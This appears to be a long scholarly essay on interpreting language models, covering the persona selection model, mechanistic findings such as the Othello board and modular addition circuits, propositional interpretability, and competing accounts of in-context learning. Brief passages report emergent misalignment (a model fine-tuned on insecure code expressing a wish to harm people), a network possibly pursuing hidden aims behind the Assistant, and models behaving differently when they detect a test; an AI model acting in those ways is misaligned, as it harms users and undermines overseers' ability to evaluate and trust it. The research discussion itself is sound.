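The phrase "only predicts the next token", which people often use to support the parrot view, describes a language model's task (Marr's computational level) but doesn't specify how the model performs it. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a network might recall the same problem from its training text, estimate, or multiply, and all three would be next-token prediction. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue that inferring mere memorisation from a simple training objective rests on misconceptions about optimisation and cognitive capacity.

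The same mistake can also be made in the other direction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses this multiplication to argue that accurate prediction requires understanding the algorithm. But accurate prediction requires only producing the right tokens, which for a single problem the network could do from a stored solution. The argument is stronger for a network that gets thousands of unfamiliar problems right, though even then it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

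### The network and the characters it writes

The simulator view starts from the fact that the training text has many authors and speakers. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described what chatbots do as role play. Marks and colleagues draw on both, among other sources, and propose that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Further training on dialogues then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with.

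The view depends on distinguishing the network from the character. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story, partly written by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. It makes sense to say that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this, but nobody would conclude that the network wants a job. Likewise, Marks and colleagues are happy to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, but consider it much more doubtful to attribute them to the network.

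On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, which helps to explain *emergent misalignment*. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a desire to harm people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful programmer and not a saboteur. A careful programmer writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and a saboteur does so half the time. After one insecure answer, the odds fall to 0.99 to 0.5, so the probability of a saboteur rises from 1% to about 34%. If the user had asked for insecure code and both characters would have complied, the odds would not have changed. Consistent with this, models trained on the same code with prompts that explicitly request it do not become broadly misaligned.

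The view implies that the Assistant shares its internal representations with other characters. Marks and colleagues note that further training could instead have built the Assistant from scratch, but they report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on the assistant made from it. Features that respond to human sarcasm, secrecy and sycophancy in ordinary text also produce those behaviours in the Assistant when researchers inject them. Evidence that the Assistant's traits depend on features no other character uses would count heavily against the view.

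Shared features are weaker evidence than they seem, because any network made by adjusting another would probably reuse much of the original. The behavioural evidence is also hard to assess. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which fits a network drawing on human characters, but a model that only repeats patterns from human text would produce the same phrases. With enough possible characters, one can also nearly always find one who would have acted as the model did. The code experiments are more persuasive because the view explains why changing only the request changes what the model learns.

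In Anthropic's shorter article on the *persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues are confident that personas matter a great deal to how current assistants behave, but less confident that they explain everything. They describe two opposite possibilities. The network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only when this serves them. This view is known as the masked "shoggoth", after a fictional monster. Or the network might be more like an operating system, which runs the character and has no aims of its own. Finding a representation of a goal that steered the output in the same direction whichever character was speaking would be evidence against the operating-system view.

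### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that some of the mechanisms in language models amount to understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, a broad idea that many philosophers defend. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the network connects.

| Tier | What the network connects | Form inside the network | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
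| Conceptual | different appearances of one thing | a feature | the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | things and the facts about them | links between features, updated as facts change | an Othello board |
| Principled | many facts under one rule | a circuit | addition on a circle |

The first example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. Its activation was strongest only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model responded that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

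For the second tier, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square. The network made legal moves even in a quarter of the game tree left out of its training. Probes recovered the board from its activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When the researchers changed the colour of a disc in this internal record, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

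These probes were nonlinear, and linear ones had failed. This leaves room for the objection that a trained classifier could also find the jet stream in the numbers of a climate simulation, though nobody would say the simulation understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Neel Nanda and colleagues later recovered the board with linear probes by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They also point to the interventions, but these are less decisive here, since altering the winds in a simulated jet stream would change the simulated weather too. The linear result is the better reply because it shows the network keeps the state of each square in a simple, separate form.

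This is evidence against the strict parrot view, whether or not it counts as understanding, because the board appears nowhere in the training text and the network uses its record of the board to predict. A defender of the parrot view can fairly say that a small network trained on one closed game is weak evidence about a model trained on English. The network also relied less on the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

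The third tier has the most complete example. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle and to combine them with the trigonometric formulas for adding angles. It scores each possible answer $c$ roughly as

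$$\text{score}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. For 55 + 71 and $k = 1$, the correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close. With $k = 2$ the peak is narrower, but 69 and 70 now score 0.998 as well. On the first circle those two score close to −1, so adding the circles together rules them out. The network used five values of $k$.

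At different stages of training, the researchers disabled this circuit to test the memorised answers alone, and disabled everything else to test the circuit alone. The circuit formed gradually while the network was still relying on memory. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The same network, trained on the same task, went from recalling answers to calculating them, so the task doesn't determine the method.

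Large models use both kinds of method at once. Beckmann and Queloz call them a "motley mix" of mechanisms with little central control. In one study, a circuit handled the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could override it. Models were less likely to accept a valid argument that began "All apples are vegetations" than a valid one about edible fruit. The parrot view and the understanding view can therefore both be right about the same model, and can even describe different influences on the same answer.

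### From a feature to a concept

The findings support this conclusion only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the results bear fully on the debate only as part of such a theory. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience could accept every experiment and still deny that the addition network understands anything.

The gap already exists at the first tier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" can mean either the *vehicle*, which is a part or pattern inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, or the *content*, which is what the vehicle represents. Templeton and colleagues located a vehicle and showed what it does. But a direction that represents the bridge and one that represents text about the bridge could respond to the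 same passages and have the same effects on the output. We need a theory of representation to say which of these the network has.

Beckmann and Queloz offer a theory of representation drawn from philosophers of biology. On this theory, a state represents the bridge if it has the *function* of doing so, and it gets that function from a history of selection. Training selects states because they help prediction, so the feature has a function and can be wrong, as it was when the model described itself as a bridge. They could add that we need a theory to attribute concepts to other people too. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a proof from circuits alone, but it doesn't settle what training selected the feature for, since tracking text about the bridge helps prediction just as much as tracking the bridge itself.

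Their account would be weaker if a supposedly unifying feature turned out to be a collection of separate responses to particular wordings. There are already some signs of this for facts. Researchers edited a language model, GPT-J, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised travelling to Rome to see the tower. But when other researchers gave an edited model the fact in reverse, beginning with Rome and asking for its tower, it did not name the Eiffel Tower.

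### From concepts to beliefs

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses this editing experiment as an early attempt to go beyond finding concepts. He wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A *proposition* is something that can be true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and a *propositional attitude* is a stance towards one, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers thinks a list of active concepts leaves out too much. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would still need to know whether the system has it as a goal or merely as a prediction. The lens that found "spider" in Claude's activations has the same limitation,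 because it gives a list of words.

His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning and 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win. He uses a notion of attitudes broader than belief in the full human sense, under which even a thermostat represents the present temperature and has a goal temperature.

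To get from activations to propositions, researchers need rules for what a state represents. Most philosophical theories rely on one or both of Harding's first two criteria, the information a state carries and how the system uses it. Chalmers describes a partial method for identifying whole propositions. Separate probes find the names and countries in a text, another finds which name the network has linked to which country, and the output is a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy". Researchers still have to choose the kinds of statement in advance, and the method doesn't distinguish believing that Greg lives in Italy from supposing it.

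Chalmers's view therefore requires considerable structure inside the network. The network must tie concepts together and treat a proposition differently depending on whether it is a goal, a judgement or a supposition. If its internal states were the same in all these cases, a log would have no attitudes to record. Chalmers accepts that no complete theory of content exists yet and expects the work to take decades.

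### The argument for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers in this programme are looking in the wrong place. As they describe it, researchers list criteria for belief, find an internal state and check whether it meets them. On one influential list, beliefs should be mostly true, fit together, apply across many subjects and guide what the system does. Friedman and Duede argue that the available methods are too fragile to show that a state is a belief rather than something similar.

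Their best example is *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for a practical purpose without necessarily believing it. A defence lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Her acceptance guides what she says and fits with the other things she accepts, so it has most of the marks on the list. We can tell it from belief by watching her in other settings, because a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same when the stakes change. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones doesn't compare behaviour across settings in this way.

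They also worry that the results depend on the concepts researchers start with. The Othello probes worked with the labels "mine" and "yours" but failed with "black" and "white". A probe meant to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, since the two coincide on most test sentences. One such probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, although later probes have done better.

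Even a clear internal finding can support two interpretations. When Claude plans a rhyme, an alternative rhyme can also influence the line it writes. The philosopher Iwan Williams saw this as in tension with the commitment that an intention involves. Friedman and Duede reply that people who plan sensibly also keep a backup plan.

They propose starting with how a model behaves across many kinds of conversation, varying its prompts, tools, earlier context and training. They borrow the argument from neuroscientists who pointed out that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. In one experiment they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models about issues such as a ban on single-use plastics, then watched which utensils the models chose. Both the stated opinions and the choices often changed after the models debated the issue or read about it. A company can use this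 result to decide how far to trust a model in long conversations without settling whether the model has beliefs.

Chalmers's side can fairly answer that behaviour is ambiguous too. Keller and Eisenmann review tests of whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In one, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what the person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 often passed, perhaps because its training text included such stories. It failed when the bag was transparent, which suggested that it wasn't tracking beliefs. But later researchers removed many of the errors by spelling out what a transparent bag lets a person see, so the models may have had more trouble understanding transparency than tracking beliefs. Friedman and Duede could rightly reply that this discovery took more behavioural tests, but the tests still don't show what the models did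 when they passed.

Lee, Liu and colleagues go further in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), arguing that trustworthy interpretations would be a richer form of evaluation than benchmarks' snapshots of behaviour. Williams and colleagues consider the contrast between mechanism and behaviour misleading, because researchers establish what a component does from its effect on the output. Friedman and Duede accept much of this. They want mechanistic work to continue, and they acknowledge that models' reports about themselves are often misleading and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

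The argument about acceptance therefore shows that researchers need to use a probe across varied situations, not that they can do without probes. They could vary the evidence and the stakes separately while recording the same internal state, and see which changes it. Friedman and Duede's programme includes no claims about the inside of the network, so no internal finding could refute it. But it would lose much of its appeal if internal measurements predicted behaviour in new settings better than earlier behaviour did.

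Both sides also have to decide whose beliefs they are studying. A network that continues the story of Linda and David has to track what David wants and what Linda wrongly assumes, so a log of its "beliefs" would need to record who holds each one. The plastics experiment raises the same question, because a model that changes its answer after a debate might have revised its view or started to write a more agreeable Assistant. The second explanation would be more likely if the debate strengthened a feature for agreeableness but did not change the model's representation of the facts about plastics.

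## Where the readings predict different behaviour: learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a promising test of the circuit, learning and Bayesian readings, because all three are meant to explain it. Researchers can change the examples, the training data or the network's parts, and check which reading predicted the result. Disputes about what a model believes or understands are less promising, because the two sides would rarely accept the same measurement.

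| Change | Circuit: induction heads copy from matching examples | Learning: the pass runs gradient descent on the examples | Bayesian: the pass infers the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| reorder the examples | may matter, since attention can depend on position | no effect for a full batch, some effect if it takes one example at a time | no effect if the reader is sure that order carries no information |
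| add examples | better, with more to copy from | better, with more data to fit | better, as the task becomes clearer |
| train on more varied tasks | no clear prediction | little change once the network has learned the algorithm | a wider prior, so better results on new tasks |
| remove particular heads | losing induction heads does most of the damage | no prediction about which heads matter | no prediction about which heads matter |

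The second row can't distinguish between the readings, because any sensible method does better with more data. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a trained network's error into a *Bayes gap*, which is its distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor, and a *posterior variance*, which even the ideal predictor can't avoid. The posterior variance doesn't depend on the network and shrinks as the context grows, so a network could improve with every example without getting closer to the ideal predictor.

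### The order of the examples

Language models' predictions often depend on the order of examples when it shouldn't matter, as both the martingale test and the objections to gradient descent showed. This counts equally against full-batch gradient descent and against Bayesian inference that assumes order doesn't matter.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measured how much accuracy varied across five random orders of the same examples in Qwen models with 14 billion parameters. As the number of examples grew, the variation shrank on classification tasks but increased on reasoning tasks, where each example included a worked solution. The paper takes the increase as a sign that the models learn from the solutions in sequence. But a standard deviation calculated from five orders is uncertain by about a third, and the finding is compatible with any process in which earlier text affects how the models handle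 later text.

Sensitivity to order also depends on training. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict people's responses in psychology experiments, then shuffled the earlier trials in 50 ways. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and the order of trials carries no information. It did change them in another task, where order mattered. The Bayesian reading explains this easily, since a Bayesian reader should learn from experience when order matters. A network that learned its own learning algorithm in training could also have learned this.

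### Two predictors for one prompt

Changing the variety of training tasks distinguishes the readings better. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of input-answer pairs. In each sequence, a hidden vector $w$ produced the answers, $y = w \cdot x$ plus some noise. Earlier experiments of this kind had used a new $w$ for every sequence, but Raventós and colleagues took every $w$ from a set of $M$ vectors fixed before training.

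A Bayesian who knows these $M$ tasks, and knows that they are equally common, would estimate the hidden vector as

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w^{(l)}\!\cdot x_j)^2\big)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The estimate is an average of the training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. Raventós and colleagues call it dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error".

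A different Bayesian expects any vector whatever, with each component drawn from a bell curve of variance 1. The best estimate is then *ridge regression*:

$$\hat w = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the answers. The term $\sigma^2 I$ pulls the estimate towards zero, but its influence shrinks as examples accumulate.

Take the prompt from the section on gradient descent, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) followed by the input 3. Suppose that $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and that training included only two tasks, $w = 1$ and $w = 2.5$. The squared errors add up to 5 for the first task and 1.25 for the second, so dMMSE gives the second more than 99.9% of the weight and predicts 7.5. Ridge regression gives $w = 10/5.25 \approx 1.90$ and predicts 5.7. The pairs lie on the line $y = 2x$, which gives 6. With more pairs from this line, ridge regression gets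 closer to 6, but dMMSE stays at 7.5 because it assigns zero probability to $w = 2$.

Gradient descent also reaches the ridge regression solution if it runs to completion on the sum of squared errors plus the penalty $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$. On this task, then, a learner that runs gradient descent to completion and a Bayesian with a broad prior give the same answer to every prompt, so the two readings disagree only about the steps in between. A one-layer network stops after a single step of gradient descent, which gave a prediction of 3 in the earlier example. That is easy to distinguish from both 5.7 and 7.5.

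### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on prompts with up to 16 examples, using vectors with eight components. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like dMMSE, doing as well as possible on those tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression, and it soon did much better than dMMSE on new tasks.

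More training had opposite effects on either side of a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences from each task made the network more like dMMSE below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though dMMSE has the lower training loss. In a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training for four times as long didn't move it.

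Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network was using an imprecise version of its list of tasks. They replaced each task in dMMSE with a cloud of similar ones. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this modified dMMSE, even when they chose the best possible size for the clouds.

Their title calls this behaviour "non-Bayesian" because they compare the network with a Bayesian whose prior is exactly the set of training tasks. The result refutes the claim that a transformer always becomes that Bayesian, but not the Bayesian reading in general, because ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a broader prior. The experiment also counts against the learning reading, because a network that fits a new linear model to each prompt should handle unfamiliar tasks, and the networks trained on few tasks couldn't.

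### Four algorithms for one task

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found four strategies instead of two. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a set of 4 to 2,048 *Markov chains*, which are like hidden Markov models except that the states are visible. The network could use either of two statistics, and it could either compare that statistic with the training chains or rely on the prompt alone.

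| | How often each state occurs | Which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh up the training chains | unigram retrieval | bigram retrieval |
| Estimate from the prompt alone | unigram inference | bigram inference |

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the prompt is A B A B A B A. Unigram inference gives B a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43, because B fills three of the seven positions. Bigram inference uses only what came after each A, which was B all three times. Park and colleagues add 1 to the count for each possible next state, so this method gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. Rearranging the prompt as A A B B A B A leaves the unigram answer at 0.43 but lowers the bigram answer to 0.6. Park and colleagues shuffled prompts in this way to find out which statistic a network used. To detect retrieval, they gave the network sequences from an unfamiliar chain and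 checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to random ones.

Bigram inference is close to what an induction head does. A Bayesian who initially considers all transition probabilities equally likely would also add 1 to each count. We can therefore describe the same predictions in terms of the part of the model that looks up the earlier states (the circuit reading) or the prior under which that lookup is optimal (the Bayesian reading).

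The dominant strategy depended on the number of chains and the amount of training. With 64 chains, the network moved from unigram to bigram inference, then began a slow shift to bigram retrieval after about 1,000 training steps. Retrieval worked better on the training chains but worse on new ones, so the network gradually lost some of its earlier ability to predict new chains. Researchers call this loss the *transience* of in-context learning.

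Park and colleagues reproduced the network's predictions almost perfectly as a weighted average of the four algorithms. The good fit is not very surprising, because they used separate weights for every stage of training. In a harder test, they fitted the weights only on sequences from the training chains and used them to predict the network's performance on new chains. These predictions followed the rise and later decline in its performance. They also found some preliminary evidence inside the network. They could reconstruct the training chains from its feed-forward neurons while it was using retrieval, but not while it was using bigram inference.

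"Competition" may be too simple a description of how the strategies interact. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that one strategy can help another develop before replacing it. In its experiments, the final strategy combined information stored in the weights with information from the context.

### Loss against complexity

Dropping a strategy that works on new tasks looks like a mistake, and so does adopting it in the first place when memorising would lower the training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They compare a *memorising* predictor, which considers only the training tasks, with a *generalising* predictor, which considers every task that could have been drawn. For linear regression these are dMMSE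 and ridge regression. They propose that the network's prediction is a mixture,

$$P = s(\eta)\,P_{\text{mem}} + \big(1 - s(\eta)\big)\,P_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K,$$

where $s(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ lies between 0 and 1 and $N$ is the number of training steps. $\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorising lowers the average training loss. $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity, equal to $\ln 2$ times the difference between the two predictors' complexities after raising each to the power $\beta$. To estimate a predictor's complexity, the researchers compressed its code and data with several programs and took the smallest result. More training tasks make the list longer and the penalty larger.

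Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$ and $\Delta K = 5$ (made-up values). After 100 steps, $\eta = -4$ and memorising gets 2% of the weight. The two predictors have equal weight after 2,500 steps, and memorising gets 99% after 10,000. If $\Delta K$ were 10, they would not have equal weight until step 10,000, so doubling the complexity penalty quadruples the time this takes.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of task. In the first, the network had to work out the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a series of draws. The others were linear regression and classification, in which the network learned labels for items. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using checkpoints from 11 training runs, and also predicted the behaviour of networks left out of the fit. Across variations in network width, prompt length and task dimension, the average $R^2$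 for regression was 0.97. For the urns, the formula's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the network's, and for classification the formula agreed with the network 92% of the time.

This is an impressive fit for three numbers, and because compression constrains the complexity penalty, it is harder to dismiss the Bayesian account as relying on a convenient prior chosen afterwards. But the formula describes only the outputs, not how the weights implement either predictor. The term $s(\eta)$ also depends on training but not on the prompt, whereas a thorough Bayesian would give memorising less weight after reading a prompt that none of the training tasks could plausibly have produced. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to prompts from the training tasks, so it is still unclear whether the networks do this.

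The claim that the trade-off happens during training is different from a claim about updating beliefs in a forward pass. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that a network can approximate Bayesian predictions even if its training is not Bayesian updating over the weights.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about the threshold. They argue that a network with many training tasks still drifts towards memorising, but so slowly that nobody may train it long enough to notice. In the urn task, they observed a slow drift even with many training tasks. Raventós and colleagues had seen regression networks move away from memorising throughout training. The two groups may have found different behaviour because they used different tasks, and much longer regression runs would be needed to show whether those networks eventually start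 drifting towards it. Both groups agree that a network trained on enough different tasks handles new ones for as long as anyone has trained it.

### Removing induction heads and function-vector heads

The circuit reading makes the most specific prediction about what happens when attention heads are removed. One candidate mechanism for learning from examples in the prompt is the induction head. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) identifies another, in which a small number of attention heads carry a compact summary of the task in the prompt, called a *function vector*. Adding the vector for antonyms to the model's activations can make it give an antonym even when the prompt contains no examples.

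To find these heads, researchers take a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" and shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over unshuffled antonym prompts. If this raises the probability of "slow" from 5% to 12%, the head's score on that prompt is 0.07.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads.

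They then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Because of the correlation, they repeated the test while leaving the top function-vector heads intact.

| What they measured | Smallest models | Larger models |
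|---|---|---|
| accuracy on tasks with examples | in the 70-million model, both types matter about equally | above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads does about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads does much more |
| gain from a longer text | below 160 million parameters, neither type matters much more than random heads | above 345 million, induction heads matter more, but their lead shrinks with size |

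The second measure is the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which made the original case for induction heads, relied on this measure, which can be misleading. The paper found that removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and removing a head raises these to 3.5 and 2.9. The model has become worse at both positions, but the measured gain from context has risen from 0.4 to 0.6.

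So the two groups were partly measuring different abilities. Yin and Steinhardt's results are strong evidence against the claim that induction heads drive learning from examples in larger models. On these results, induction heads still have a role in predicting later parts of a long text, and perhaps in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Accuracy on tasks with examples also began to rise when the induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads did.

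Later studies make these effects harder to interpret. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models, which reduced the gain from context by 3.6% to 63.7%. The smallest loss was in GPT-2 large, probably because other heads compensated. Removing a whole group of heads can also hide differences among them, as *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found in three Pythia models. Removing only the function-vector heads that worked against the task raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

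We can't use these findings to decide between the learning and Bayesian readings. In the regression task, both readings involve an estimate $\hat w$ that summarizes the examples and can be applied to any new input. A function vector plays a similar role in a language model. We could call it the result of learning or a belief about the task, and in either case we would expect removing it to hurt performance a lot.

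### How much carries over to large language models

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the head-removal comparison with models of about 3 billion parameters. They trained a standard model, a *grown* model, which started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated some of them, and a *looped* model, which used one block of layers twice in each pass. They trained all three on the same text in the same order. In each model, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads caused the greater loss in the gain from a longer text. Yin and Steinhardt's main finding therefore holds for newly trained models and a different architecture.

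But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads in its original four layers. In small image-classification experiments where networks could memorise the labels instead of learning them from context, grown and looped networks also kept more of their ability to learn from context than a standard network of the same depth. An account based only on the training data, such as the simplest Bayesian one, doesn't explain these differences. Wurgaft and colleagues' account could explain them if a network's structure makes some strategies simpler to implement, but their compression estimate doesn't take structure into account.

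The regression thresholds are much harder to transfer. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks or count them. Larger networks can also memorise more. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared. A large language model has far more capacity than these networks, but its training text is also far more varied, and the small experiments don't show which difference matters more.

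*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) tested current commercial models on a question with a known Bayesian answer. The prompt described a function that assigns each whole number from 0 to 15 a number from the same range, never using one twice, and gave some of the function's values. Half of the functions in the test were their own inverses. If $f(3) = 9$, a function that is its own inverse must have $f(9) = 3$, while an ordinary one has a 1 in 15 chance of this, so a matching pair is good evidence that the function is its own inverse. With more evidence, predictions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models all became more certain and shifted towards the right kind of function. But their uncertainty was about 55 times further from the correct values than that of a small transformer trained for the task. Results from the small networks therefore predicted the direction of the large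 models' updates much better than their precision.

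## When a network computes something and when it can only be described that way

On the linear regression task, the learning and Bayesian interpretations can predict all the same answers and differ only in the intermediate steps. To find out which steps a network takes, researchers must decide which of its activations correspond to which quantities in the proposed algorithm. Philosophers have argued for decades that if there are too few constraints on how to match them, almost any object counts as running almost any program.

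### A wall that runs a word processor

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to philosophers, Searle (2002) claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, an early word processor. A wall contains a vast number of moving molecules, and he held that some pattern in their movements has the same formal structure as the program. On the textbook definition, a computer is anything to which we can assign 0s, 1s and transitions between them. He concluded that a big enough wall runs every program, including any that the brain runs.

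Searle's deeper objection was that physical states are computational only relative to an interpreter. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made from, but a voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation, which required causal relations among the program's states, could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. He thought this wouldn't answer his objection, because those states would still depend on an interpreter.

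Hilary Putnam gave a more detailed argument in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets it out step by step. A *finite-state automaton* is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. A rock between 12:00 and 12:07 is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences keep changing it slightly. Each of the seven minutes therefore has its own set of physical states, $s_1$ to $s_7$. If we define *a* as "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and *b* as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through *abababa*, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA. We can match the rock to any other automaton by grouping the minutes differently.

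The argument relies on a loose account of what it takes to run a program, called the "simple mapping account". The object's physical states must map to the program's states, and whenever the program would go from one state to another, the object must go through the corresponding physical states. *Computation in Context* (2024) points out that the account is initially attractive because it suits many kinds of computational model.

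### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to make its transitions. A machine that implements the automaton must be one that *would* go to state *b* *if* it were in state *a*. If a gust of wind had hit the rock at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a different state. One could also object that "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" isn't a natural state of a rock, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule this one out.

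The automaton may also have rules, such as "C leads to A", for states it doesn't enter on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to these rules. So Putnam has matched only a single run of the automaton, known as a *trace*. Bishop's reply, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements such a trace over a limited period.

Chalmers then shows that his own requirement is too easy to meet. Suppose an automaton's rules are that A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. Suppose also that an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. We can label the clock's ticks A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and C, A, B, A and so on when it is at 2. Whichever of these states the object is in, it would move to a state with the correct label. Chalmers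 proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

His solution was to require more structure within each state. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) summarise it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, each state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* has several components, like the entries in a list. The physical system must have parts that correspond to these components, and the causal relations among the parts must match the automaton's rules, so a single clock reading that stands for the whole list no longer qualifies.

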